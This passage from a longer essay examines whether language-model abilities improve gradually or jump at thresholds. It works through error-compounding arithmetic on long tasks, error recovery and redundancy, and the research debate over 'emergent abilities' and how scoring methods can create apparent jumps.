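Other commenters argued that models only interpolate, meaning that they fill in gaps between examples they have seen and fail when they have to go beyond them. One gave original proofs as an example of what models cannot do. Another reader cited a paper on AI-assisted solutions to several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to which the right expert could easily have solved them. The writer of another reply in Leiter Reports questioned the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation, arguing that language has so many dimensions that almost any new input lies outside the range of the training examples, so nearly everything a model does with new text is extrapolation. This writer, who was less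 confident about human-level AI than Chen and colleagues, thought it would be more productive to ask which procedures a model carries out and whether interfering with them changes its answers.

Leiter's own objection starts from a finding by law professors that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He attributes this to training on written opinions, which often leave out considerations that swayed the judges. This is a testable version of the octopus argument. If he's right, models should do worst where the written record is least complete, however much of it they're trained on.

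## How small changes in error and recovery produce large changes in success

Even if language models improve gradually, they can go from failing almost every attempt at a long job to finishing most of them. Arithmetic could explain much of this change, because long jobs magnify small differences in reliability, whether the work is done by a language model, a person or a machine on a production line.

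Suppose a company gives a language model 300 invoices to enter in a ledger, and the ledger is useful only if every entry is right. The simplest calculation assumes that the model enters each invoice correctly with the same probability p, that a mistake on one invoice doesn't affect the others, and that nobody corrects mistakes. The chance that the first two entries are both right is then p × p, and the chance that n entries are all right is pⁿ.

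The horizon length is the number of steps at which this chance falls to some chosen level s. Setting pⁿ equal to s and taking logarithms gives:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

At s = 50%, a model that gets 99% of steps right has a horizon length of 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has a horizon length of 693. When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the step error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times as long. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% cuts the horizon to about a third, whatever the model's accuracy.

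The table below shows what happens to three jobs if each new generation of models halves the step error rate.

| Step error rate | Success on 10 invoices | Success on 100 invoices | Success on 1,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 43% | 0.02% | almost 0 |
| 4% | 66% | 2% | almost 0 |
| 2% | 82% | 13% | almost 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.25% | 98% | 78% | 8% |

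Someone who tests these models on ten invoices will think progress is slowing. With a hundred invoices, success rises from 2% to 61% in three generations. With a thousand, it hardly changes until the last row.

Halving the step error rate raises the success rate to roughly its square root, so two halvings take success from 13% to 37% and then to 61%. One halving adds at most about 25 percentage points, when success goes from 25% to 50%. To go from 5% to 90%, a model has to cut its step error rate about 28-fold, which is nearly five halvings. If success rose that far while the step error rate only halved, something other than accumulation must have contributed.

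### LeCun's argument and its converse

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, uses the same formula to argue that language models can't become reliable. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) treats each token as a step. If each token has probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He calls this "not fixable (without a major redesign)", and favours a system that would plan an answer in an abstract form before putting it into words.

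Since tokens are short, even a modest answer has many steps. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens if the error rate per token, e, is 1%, and about every 700 tokens, or roughly a page of text, if e is 0.1%.

LeCun knows that this depends on assuming errors are independent. He calls that "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, but a moment later he says that the drift into nonsense is exponential. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he stated the assumption on a slide in September 2025 and still called the problem unfixable. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he leaves out the formula and lists three other limitations of language models: they try to predict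 details nobody could predict, they lack a model of the world to plan with, and nobody can train them on every question people might ask. He may have left it out only because Manyika had asked about using AI in science.

If LeCun is right, there is something like a line between systems that write one token after another and systems that plan. But his formula, (1 − e)ⁿ, applies to anything that works in steps. A clerk who gets 1% of entries wrong and never checks them has a 5% chance of producing a clean ledger of 300 invoices. People finish long jobs because they go back and fix mistakes, so the argument works only if language models can't. Miranda lists this as one of three assumptions behind the formula, along with a constant error rate and independent errors. He proposes a test on models that work with a checker, such as a program that verifies each line of a mathematical proof. If a calculation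 that allows for recovery from errors fits their results better than (1 − e)ⁿ, then LeCun's algebra is correct but doesn't apply to these models. Miranda doesn't report any results.

There is also some doubt about what counts as leaving the set of correct answers. A contributor to *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that a text can differ from everything in the training data and still be coherent and true.

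Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the formula to argue that if small error rates ruin long tasks, small reductions in those rates must make much longer tasks possible. Suppose the horizon length doubles with each generation of models, from 1 step to 2, then 4, up to 128. The required step accuracies are 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98%, 98.9% and 99.5%. The first doubling requires a gain of 21 percentage points, and the last requires about half a point. A test made of short questions would therefore show progress slowing almost to a stop while the length of task the models can finish keeps doubling.

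The two readings are compatible. LeCun shows that, at a fixed error rate, success becomes less likely as the task gets longer. Sinha and colleagues show that lowering the error rate allows longer tasks to be completed with the same success rate. They disagree about how low the error rate can go.

In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) think that reducing the error takes too many resources. They use a generous estimate, in which error is proportional to the size of the model or data set raised to the power of −0.1. Halving the error would then take models or data sets about a thousand times larger. For computation, the exponent is about −0.05, so halving the error would take about a million times more computation. On those figures, developers won't move far down the table by building larger models.

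But Coveney and Succi treat the loss as the error rate, which they acknowledge isn't quite right. A model's loss goes up when it can't tell whether the next word will be "total" or "sum", although either word would be fine. The rate of real mistakes can therefore fall much faster than the loss. Developers can also reduce mistakes by training a model on worked solutions or giving it a calculator. So the argument is a good reason to doubt that scale alone will make models reliable, but a weaker reason to doubt that any method will.

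### What recovery adds

In the ledger example, a mistake does no harm if the model notices it and corrects the entry in time. Let e be the step error rate and r the recovery rate, the share of errors that the model repairs before they spoil the result. A step spoils the ledger only if the model makes an error, which has probability e, and then fails to repair it, which has probability 1 − r. The chance of success over n steps is therefore:

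(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

For the 300 invoices, this gives:

| Step error rate | Recovery rate | Unrepaired errors per step | Success over 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 0.25% | 47% |
| 1% | 80% | 0.2% | 55% |
| 0.5% | 80% | 0.1% | 74% |

The model in the second row succeeds 22% of the time. If it makes half as many errors, its success rises to 47%. If it makes just as many but catches eight in ten of them instead of five, success rises to 55%. With both changes, success rises to 74%. All that has changed is that the model makes one error in 200 entries instead of one in 100, and catches more of its errors. But someone who looked only at finished ledgers would see a model that usually failed become one that usually succeeds, and might well conclude that it had gained a new ability.

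Better checking lengthens the horizon more when the recovery rate is already high. With a 1% step error rate, raising the recovery rate from 0% to 10% lengthens the horizon from 69 steps to 77. Raising it from 90% to 99% lengthens the horizon from 693 steps to about 6,900, because only a tenth as many errors go uncorrected.

The formula leaves out the time repairs take and the errors that can occur during them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. If a model makes errors on 1% of steps and each repair takes ten steps, the 300-step job grows to only about 333 steps. If each repair takes a hundred steps, it introduces one new error on average, and the job may never end.

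Recovery may also improve separately from accuracy. In *Recoverability Has a Law*, Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026) gave four open models several procedures for handling failed software tools, and they conclude that recovery depends more on how a model interacts with its tools than on its size. The models had between 8 and 32 billion parameters, which is a narrow range to support such a broad conclusion. The paper also uses "recovery rate" to mean the share of whole runs that succeed, so its figures can't be used in the formula above.

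### Errors that wait

The recovery formula treats every error as either repaired or fatal. But a wrong entry may sit in the ledger for some time before the company pays a supplier the wrong amount. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues describe a three-state model that allows for this delay. A run is sound if nothing is wrong, contaminated if it contains an error that can still be corrected, and failed if the damage is permanent. At each step, a sound run may become contaminated, and a contaminated run may become sound again, fail or stay contaminated.

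Wang and colleagues illustrate this with numbers they chose rather than measured. At each step, a sound run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. Without repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps, and about half of those are contaminated. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of being repaired at each step, about 60% survive, and nearly all of them are sound.

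Recovery from an error therefore depends on whether repair or failure comes first. With a 25% chance of repair and a 5% chance of failure at each step, repair comes first five times out of six, a recovery rate of about 83%. With an error rate of 3%, the recovery formula then gives a 61% chance of success over 100 steps, close to the result of the fuller calculation.

If errors do damage five times as fast, a contaminated run has a 25% chance of failing at each step. The recovery rate then drops to 50% and only about 24% of runs survive, even though the language model is no worse. The recovery rate therefore depends on the setting as well as the model. For example, a model that drafts payments for someone to approve later has more time to find its mistakes than one that sends the money itself.

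Wang and colleagues conclude that survival over a long run depends mainly on the chance of repair. This is true of their example, where the chance of repair rises from zero to 25% and the error rate stays fixed. But halving the error rate without any repair would also raise survival substantially, from about 11% to 31%.

### Reliable wholes from unreliable parts

Any constant rate of unrepaired errors ruins a long enough job, but redundancy can prevent this. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1956) asked how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. Leverentz and Thomas (2018), in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, sum up his answer as adding enough redundancy to drive the probability of error to zero.

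If three copies of a part each fail 10% of the time, and fail independently, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. A vote among three such groups lowers the error to 0.23%, and one more round, with 27 copies in all, lowers it to about 1 in 60,000. But if each part is wrong 60% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, and further rounds increase the error. With perfect vote-counting, the critical error rate, above which voting makes the result worse, is 50%.

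Real vote-counters fail too, so the parts have to be more reliable than that. For one standard class of circuits, in which the counters are unreliable three-input parts, the critical failure rate is one in six. The last counter could still fail and give a wrong answer, so von Neumann carried each signal on a bundle of wires and read the value that nearly all of them carried. A few bad wires then make no difference, and the chance that too many fail at once shrinks rapidly as the bundle grows.

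Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, applies the idea to thought in *Increasingly bizarre typos?* He argues that a fairly small amount of error correction is almost as good as an infinite amount, provided the basic error rate is below the threshold. People correct their errors unevenly, so someone can catch a misspelling at once but keep a false political belief for decades. An AI that designed itself could add error correction wherever it was needed, and Irving expects that it could choose to make practically no errors.

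Irving cautions that someone or something has to be able to tell what an error is, which is hard when the product is an idea. But he argues that it is often much easier to recognise a mistake in a thought than to have the thought. He bases this on the claim that P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems are harder to solve than their answers are to check, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. He also worries that too much correction would stifle the loose associations that creative thinking depends on, so he suggests thinking near the critical error rate and then going back over the important thoughts more rigorously.

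This threshold is real in mathematics, because adding more parts helps only on one side of it. In a machine of any given size, though, the change is gradual unless the redundancy is enormous. If parts fail 45% of the time, slightly below the limit for perfect vote-counting, three rounds of voting reduce the error only to 34%. Reducing it to less than one in a billion takes ten rounds and about 59,000 copies.

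The critical error rate is also a threshold for reliability rather than intelligence. The chips in a pocket calculator are far below any such rate and can add correctly for years, but as Krakauer and colleagues point out, a calculator isn't intelligent. Brains may be above the critical rate. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalls in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because they required more reliable neurons than he could expect in a real brain. If so, being below the threshold is neither sufficient nor necessary for intelligence.

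A defender of the threshold view could reply that something new still needs reliable reasoning. Irving himself says that with a lot of error, any interesting thought decays into noise within a few steps. A system that can follow an argument for a thousand steps might prove theorems that a system limited to ten never could. But systems that manage fifty or two hundred steps would fall in between, and we can't tell from the error rate whether any of them understands the argument.

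Von Neumann's result also doesn't transfer directly to language models, because it requires parts that fail independently. Asking a model three times to read an invoice and taking the majority answer removes random slips. But if the model misreads a smudged 7 as a 1, it may make the same mistake all three times. Sinha and colleagues found that combining several outputs from a model didn't reproduce the gains from using a larger one.

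### Where the assumptions fail

Errors in one run are often connected. A model commenting on a chess game may write that White has lost her queen when she hasn't, then suggest moves that make sense only if she has. Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes when their context already contains some. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of repeated runs in which a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual if the previous call was unusual.

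Connected errors affect the strictest kind of success less than one might think. If a single error ruins the ledger, later errors make no difference. Success then depends on the chance of an error at each step when every earlier step was correct. A researcher who averages over whole runs will overestimate this chance, because the average includes the bad stretches after a first mistake. Connected errors reduce success when recovery is possible, because a model that builds on its mistakes is less likely to repair them.

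Success can be more likely when errors cluster in some ledgers. Suppose a model gets 1% of entries wrong on average, and each ledger has 100 entries. If the errors are independent, 37% of ledgers have no errors. If half of the ledgers are easy, with an error rate of 0.1%, and the others have a rate of 1.9%, about 53% have no errors. If every ledger has exactly one wrong entry, none are error-free. The average accuracy per entry is the same in all three cases, so we can't predict from that average alone how often a model will complete a ledger without errors.

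The error rate may also change as a job goes on. Wang and colleagues give a more general formula, which multiplies the chances of completing each step, given that the run has reached it. The simple formula is the case where this chance is the same at every step. Suppose the error rate starts at 0.5% and climbs steadily, reaching 1.5% after 100 steps and 3.5% after 300. Success over the first 100 steps would be about 37%, the same as with a constant error rate of 1%. Extrapolating from that constant rate would predict 5% success at 300 steps, but the true figure would be about 0.2%.

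The formula for recovery also assumes that a model can detect its errors. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which researchers made software tools fail on purpose. The agents (language models that use such tools) flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials, but flagged a plausible wrong value in only 59%. If we generously assume that an agent repairs every fault it flags, these are its recovery rates. With an error on 1% of steps, the chance of completing 300 steps would then be 76% if every fault produced an explicit error message and 29% if every fault produced a plausible wrong value. A high recovery rate in a test with obvious errors may therefore mean little for work where errors are hard to see.

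### Two sources of a jump

Steps are rarely equally difficult, and failing one can ruin the whole task. If one of 300 invoices is handwritten and the model can't read handwriting at all, its chance of getting that entry right is zero. The chance of a perfect ledger is the product of the chances at every step, so it is also zero, even if the model is flawless on the other 299 invoices. If the model's successor can read handwriting and leaves errors in only 0.1% of entries, the success rate rises from 0% to 74%.

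A model's success rate can jump because small improvements at each step add up over a long task, or because the model gains an ability it lacked. Defenders of the graded view tend to emphasise the first cause. The second fits the threshold view better, because something new has appeared, but gaining an ability such as reading handwriting would not be enough to turn statistics into intelligence.

Repeated runs help to distinguish accumulated errors from a missing ability. If errors accumulate and a model has a 5% chance of success, fifty attempts will produce at least one clean ledger about 92% of the time. If the model can't read invoice 140, all fifty will fail. Fifty failures aren't conclusive, because a model with a 1% chance of success would also fail all fifty about 60% of the time. The point where each run first goes wrong is more informative. It varies between runs when errors accumulate,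 whereas a missing ability makes every run that reaches invoice 140 fail there.

Shuffling the invoices also helps to find the cause. If the model goes wrong at the handwritten invoice wherever it is placed, that invoice is the cause. The length of the job is the cause if the model tends to go wrong after about 140 entries, whatever they are. The examiner can then enter the handwritten invoice herself and let the model do the rest. If a model that always failed now succeeds most of the time, she has found the ability it lacked.

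An agent may also fail repeatedly because of a bad plan. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and judged that in 56 of them, restoring the agent to an earlier point would have repeated the fault, because the fault was in a plan or policy. Such failures look more like a missing ability than an accumulation of small errors, although the same agent might have made a better plan on another attempt.

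Even before any model finishes the job, partial progress gives evidence of whether errors are accumulating or an ability is missing. If errors accumulate, successive models should get further before their first mistake, say 30 of the 300 invoices, then 70, then 140. If an ability is missing, better models will reach invoice 140 more and more often but stop there. The later jump in success would be predictable in the first case. In the second, we could predict its size from how well the models did on everything else, but not its date from how far they had got.

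The distinction between a missing ability and accumulated errors depends on how finely one divides the task. Suppose the handwritten invoice contains a ten-digit number. A model that reads each digit correctly 60% of the time will get the whole number right about once in 165 attempts, which an examiner could easily mistake for never. At 95% per digit, it will get the whole number right about 60% of the time. Treating each invoice as a single step makes accumulated digit errors look like a missing ability.

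## Experiments on abilities that appear as models grow

Researchers comparing language models of different sizes found tasks that small models failed almost completely and large ones did well. They still disagree about whether the abilities really appear at a certain size or the scoring only makes it look that way. They may have mistaken the small models' accumulated errors for missing abilities.

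### The first reports

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of these cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and gave emergent abilities the definition that most researchers now use. On a test of an emergent ability, models score near chance, the score that guessing would earn, until they reach a certain size. Larger models score well above chance.

In most of the tests, a model reads a few solved examples and then a new question of the same kind. One of GPT-3's addition questions, from an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), was "What is 556 plus 497?" The other tests in the table are multiple-choice or similar. TruthfulQA has questions that invite popular falsehoods, MMLU covers 57 subjects from law to mathematics, and in Word in Context the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

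| Test | Smaller models | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | GPT-3: 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | GPT-3: 80% at 175 billion |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher: chance at 0.4, 1.4 and 7.1 billion | Gopher: over 20% above chance at 280 billion |
| MMLU | Chinchilla: about 25%, which is chance, at 7 billion | Chinchilla: well above chance at 70 billion |
| Word in Context | GPT-3 at 175 billion and Chinchilla at 70 billion: chance | PaLM: above chance at 540 billion |

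Many more cases came from BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tests contributed by researchers around the world. For the paper, two researchers sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They classed 67 as emergent, 58 as improving smoothly, and 45 as still at chance for every model. The other 40 fitted none of these descriptions. The researchers found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. For example, several tests of simple arithmetic improved smoothly, while one with modified rules of arithmetic jumped.

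Some of the jumps may look sudden because no models were trained at the sizes in between. Gopher's developers trained none between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, a nearly fortyfold gap. The graph of TruthfulQA scores would look the same whether the score rose steadily across that gap or jumped at 200 billion.

Wei and colleagues themselves point out that the size at which an ability appears can change. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA, another Google model, had not, though both were more than twice its size. Better training data may be the reason. Researchers first found that fine-tuning a model on written instructions helped it with new tasks only if it had at least 68 billion parameters, but others soon got a similar effect with 11 billion. This variation makes it hard to argue that intelligence starts at a particular number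 of parameters. An ability could still appear suddenly, though, even if the size at which it does so varies between models.

### How a score can make a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the models were improving smoothly and the scoring was turning smooth improvement into jumps. Their main suspect was the all-or-nothing score. If an answer has five tokens, the simple formula for the 300 invoices gives the chance that all five are right:

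| Chance of getting each token right | Wrong tokens in an average answer | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 77% |

A model that gets 50% of its tokens right does very poorly on the all-or-nothing score, while one that gets 90% right does fairly well. A model that gets 30% right gives a perfect answer about once in 400 attempts, so it will most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions.

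Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by asking four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they marked each answer as simply right or wrong, accuracy on the longer answers showed the familiar jump. They then re-marked the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to make an answer right. On this score the models improved smoothly with size. The researchers also wrote many more test questions, which showed that even the smallest model got some answers exactly right, more often than guessing would. Perfect answers became rarer as answers got longer, at roughly the rate the formula predicts.

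The formula also fits the three-digit sums well. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. For each tenfold increase in size, the share of perfect sums rose by about 21 percentage points between the two smaller models and 64 between the two larger ones. The share of correct digits grew more slowly between the larger models than between the smaller ones, at 44 points compared with 64. These figures are rough, because carrying links the digits in a sum and some answers have four digits, but they show no sign of an ability that switched on somewhere above 13 billion parameters.

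A multiple-choice question has only one answer to get right, so errors can't accumulate in the same way. Wei and colleagues had made this point a year earlier, when they called harsh marking "at best an incomplete explanation". Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice marking can also turn a gradual improvement into a sudden jump. If a model's probability for the right one of two options rises slowly from 45% to 55%, its mark goes from zero to full. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability on the right one, falls only from 0.30 to 0.20. Schaeffer and colleagues used Brier scores to re-mark tasks on which LaMDA had seemed to jump, and the jumps disappeared.

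That explains how one question can flip, but if a test has both easy and hard questions, the model will pass the halfway point on them at different sizes, and the average will rise gradually even with the harsh marking. For the whole test to jump, the model has to pass that point on many questions at about the same size, and the scoring doesn't explain why it would.

Schaeffer and colleagues also counted which scoring methods produced the reported jumps. BIG-bench used 39 main methods, and by an automatic measure at most five of them ever showed emergence. In the hand-labelled list, two methods, multiple-choice marking and requiring an exact match, accounted for more than 92% of cases. We can't tell how strongly this counts against emergence without knowing what share of all BIG-bench results used those two methods. If nearly all of them did, nearly every jump would have to come from those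 methods.

In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) argue that the automatic measure was too strict. It counted a task as emergent only if the difference between the best and worst scores was at least 100 times the typical difference between one model size and the next. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, although most people would call that a jump. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't affect the figure of 92%, which relied on people's judgement of the curves.

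To show that a scoring method can create apparent jumps in ability, Schaeffer and colleagues produced them in image networks, where nobody had reported any. One kind of network compressed and rebuilt photographs, and its average error fell smoothly as the network grew. When the researchers counted only the pictures rebuilt to within a fixed error, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Other networks got steadily better at labelling handwritten characters, but seemed to improve suddenly when they had to label several in a row without a mistake.

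Rylan Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there was no evidence of a whole "greater than the sum of its parts". The paper more cautiously says that some of the claimed abilities appear to be mirages and that language models could have others that are real.

### Jumps that remain

Partial credit is an odd way to score sums. If each digit is a token, a model that answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724 has only one token wrong, but Berti and colleagues point out that its answer is off by 7,000. They doubt that a score which gives credit for such an answer measures arithmetic. They also object that some of the curves look smooth because the vertical axis is logarithmic, and that a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% is a big jump on any axis.

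The gain is large, but the claim was that it was predictable, and a large gain can be predictable. Edit distance doesn't have to be a good measure of arithmetic, as long as it shows progress that the exact score hides. The case is weaker, though, because it rests on four models, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. It is hard to tell from so few points whether any curve is smooth.

Stronger evidence would be a task on which performance jumps even when the scoring gives partial credit. Wei and colleagues rescored three BIG-bench tasks with BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which reward an answer for resembling a reference answer. Performance still jumped on all three tasks. But two of these scores give less partial credit than they seem to. BLEU counts matching runs of one to four words and multiplies the results together, so an answer with no matching run of four can score zero. A model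 that gets each word right half the time gets a given run of four right about 6% of the time, and one that gets 80% of words right does so 41% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that BLEU and one version of ROUGE both change sharply when the error rate changes a little. A jump under BLEURT, which uses a trained network to rate how close two texts are in meaning, is harder to attribute to the scoring.

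Wei and colleagues also found that the loss on six emergent tasks was already falling at model sizes where the ordinary score was still at chance. But on the three multiple-choice tasks, the models were giving higher probability to the wrong answers as well as the right one, so the falling loss there is weaker evidence that they were improving before the score rose.

For example, a model that always puts 99% on one of two options and picks the right one half the time has an average penalty of about 2.3. A model that always puts 50% on each option has a much lower penalty, 0.69, but is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Larger models had become less extreme in this way. The probabilities of right and wrong answers moved apart only beyond a certain size, and that was when the score rose. A smoothly falling loss can therefore hide a sudden gain in telling right answers from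 wrong ones, just as an all-or-nothing score can hide a gradual gain.

### Abilities that appear at a certain loss

Developers can lower a model's loss by making it larger or training it for longer. Du and colleagues (2024), whose work Berti and colleagues describe, studied which mattered for emergence. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested each on twelve sets of tasks at many points during training. Models with the same loss tended to get the same scores, whatever their size.

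On four of the twelve tests, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below a particular value, after which they climbed quickly. Du and colleagues still found the jump on MMLU and a similar Chinese test when they replaced accuracy with Brier scores and with the probability of the right answer.

This is good evidence that harsh marking doesn't produce every jump, and it resembles the earlier example of boiling water. But Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, say that MMLU requires both knowing the subject and answering in the required format, and they cite earlier research that traces the jump to learning the format. A model might gradually learn a good deal of law and history and still score at chance because it hasn't learned to reply with a letter. Once it does, everything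 it knows starts to count at once. The model has changed, but the change is closer to learning how to fill in an exam paper than to becoming intelligent. GSM8K isn't multiple choice, so this can't explain every jump.

Gu and colleagues (2025) found a sharper case. According to Berti and colleagues, they mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and checked how many of the facts a model learned. If the biographies made up less than a critical share of the text, the model memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Above that share, it suddenly learned them. A similar jump occurred at a critical model size, and both jumps appeared in the loss, a measure with no built-in threshold. Gu and colleagues explain this by treating a model as having a limited capacity, which training allocates where it reduces the loss most. Until the facts are common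 enough or the model is large enough, that capacity goes to the rest of the web text.

This may be the clearest example of a sudden improvement in the literature, and the ability is rote memory. Anyone who takes sudden improvement as a sign that a system has crossed from statistics into intelligence has to explain why memorising biographies also improves suddenly.

The loss isn't a perfect guide to what a model can do, either. Berti and colleagues cite research by Elhady and colleagues (2025), who changed the kind of text involved and found that two models predicted text equally well but performed very differently on later tasks.

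### Models that differ only by chance

Before training starts, software fills a network with random numbers and shuffles the training text. A number called the seed determines both, so two models with the same size, data and settings can still turn out differently if their seeds differ. Because training is so expensive, researchers usually train one model at each size and plot its score as if it represented all models of that size.

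Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of tiny networks at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits. The networks wrote their answers backwards, with hints marking each digit's position. The researchers then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Most networks either could add these or couldn't, with few in between. In a similar experiment on counting, the researchers compared the scores of networks of different sizes that shared a seed. As size increased, scores rose suddenly for one seed and steadily for another.

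It is easy to see how this could mislead people. Suppose that a failed network scores 5% and a successful one scores 90%, and that the share of successes rises with size:

| Networks that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 40% | 39% | 5% |
| 60% | 56% | 90% |
| 80% | 73% | 90% |

Each network either has the ability or lacks it, and none scores anywhere near 39% or 56%. The average therefore gives the false impression that every network acquires the ability gradually. If someone trains only one network at each size, and one happens to succeed after the next smaller one happened to fail, the result looks like a threshold in size, even though only the odds of success have changed. In the addition experiment, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average and the share of successes rose much more gradually.

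The networks still split into two groups when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously, so harsh marking doesn't explain the split. They also found a real threshold, though at a smaller size than the leap. At the width they used, no network with one or two layers did well on the longer sums, but some with three layers did. Wei and colleagues had guessed that a task with several steps in sequence might need a minimum number of layers, and this looks like an example. Most three-layer networks still failed, so someone who tested only one network of each size would probably have put the threshold too high.

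Training a full-size language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They scrambled the last attention layer and the output layer, then trained the models further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all the models with half a billion parameters scored about zero. At 10%, some still scored zero, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored at least 25%. The models with 1.5 billion parameters all reached that score when MMLU questions made up only 10% of the mixture.

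The experiment shows that the split can happen outside toy networks, and that we can't assume one model is representative of others its size. But it involved repairing a damaged model rather than training one from scratch, and success mostly meant learning to answer with a letter. It doesn't show that two copies of a leading commercial model would differ in whether they can do mathematics.

The result complicates both sides of the main dispute. Defenders of gradual improvement have to accept that an individual model can firmly have an ability or lack it, while defenders of thresholds have to accept that the odds of having it can change smoothly with size and that two models of the same size can fall on different sides. If crossing such a line made a system intelligent, then one of two networks that differ only in a random number could be intelligent and the other not. Someone could accept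 that, as we accept that one of two similar seeds may sprout and the other may not, but it is a strange conclusion to draw from how models do sums.

### People who need exact answers

One could object that the jump in the score is real despite the re-marking. A customer can't use a phone number with one wrong digit, so a model that gets 3% of numbers right is useless to her, while one that gets 77% right is worth having. Some tasks also have no sensible partial mark. Wei and colleagues didn't re-mark the task of unscrambling a word, because only the whole word counts as correct.

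Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best score may depend on what people want, and say they know of no research on whether human judgement has thresholds of this kind. The objection seems right about usefulness. A company deciding whether to use a model should look at the score that matches its needs, however harsh. But usefulness can change abruptly even when nothing in the model does, just as adding one more rung, no different from the others, can make a ladder long enough to reach a window.

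Usefulness also depends on the tools used with the model. If a program can check answers, even the 3% model may be good enough, because in a hundred independent attempts it has about a 96% chance of producing at least one right answer, which the program can then pick out. So the same model could become useful to two users at different times.

Counting perfect answers therefore measures what a model can do for a user today, but per-token scores are more useful for predicting what the next model will do.

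### What later reviews found

Berti and colleagues conclude that the claimed abilities have not disappeared. But they think the debate has paid too much attention to the shape of curves, and like Krakauer and colleagues, they ask for a mechanism inside the network that produces the ability. They say researchers have tested only a handful of the 137 abilities on Wei's original list by that standard.

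Sun and Wang (2025) studied far more models and came to a different view. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang analysed the results of 1,186 open models on six tests and 4,569 on six harder ones. None of the twelve tests showed a sharp transition. Scores generally rose with size and then levelled off, at about 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and 84 billion on the harder ones, and on three of the harder tests they later fell. This is useful evidence that jumps aren't typical of models in general, but it can't rule them out in individual models, because pooling thousands of models with different data and training will blur any jumps, just as pooling networks with different seeds does.

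Many of the apparent jumps may also come from a single ability. Lu and colleagues (2023) gave 22 tasks to models from four families without any solved examples in the prompt. Berti and colleagues report that the models did little better than chance on all but two tasks, one of which needed only memory and the other a feel for grammar. Lu and colleagues inferred that the supposed abilities depend on a single one, learning from examples in the prompt. One new property that improves many unrelated tasks would be the best evidence for a threshold, but we would expect such a property to make the tasks jump together. In GPT-3, three-digit addition had begun to work at 13 billion parameters and MMLU only at 175 billion. Berti and colleagues also doubt that the finding holds for later models, which do far better on hard tests.

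### Forecasting a jump

Emergence is a practical worry because a larger model might gain a dangerous ability without warning. If abilities only seem to appear suddenly because of harsh marking, a better score should give some warning, and the addition results suggest that it can. The two smaller models had exact scores of 1% and 8%. A straight line through those scores, with model size on a logarithmic scale, predicts 32% at 175 billion parameters, but the actual exact score was 80%. A straight line through the same two models' digit accuracy reaches 100% before that size. Two points are a poor basis for any forecast, and a different curve would give different numbers, but the forecast from digit accuracy did suggest that the largest model would be able to add.

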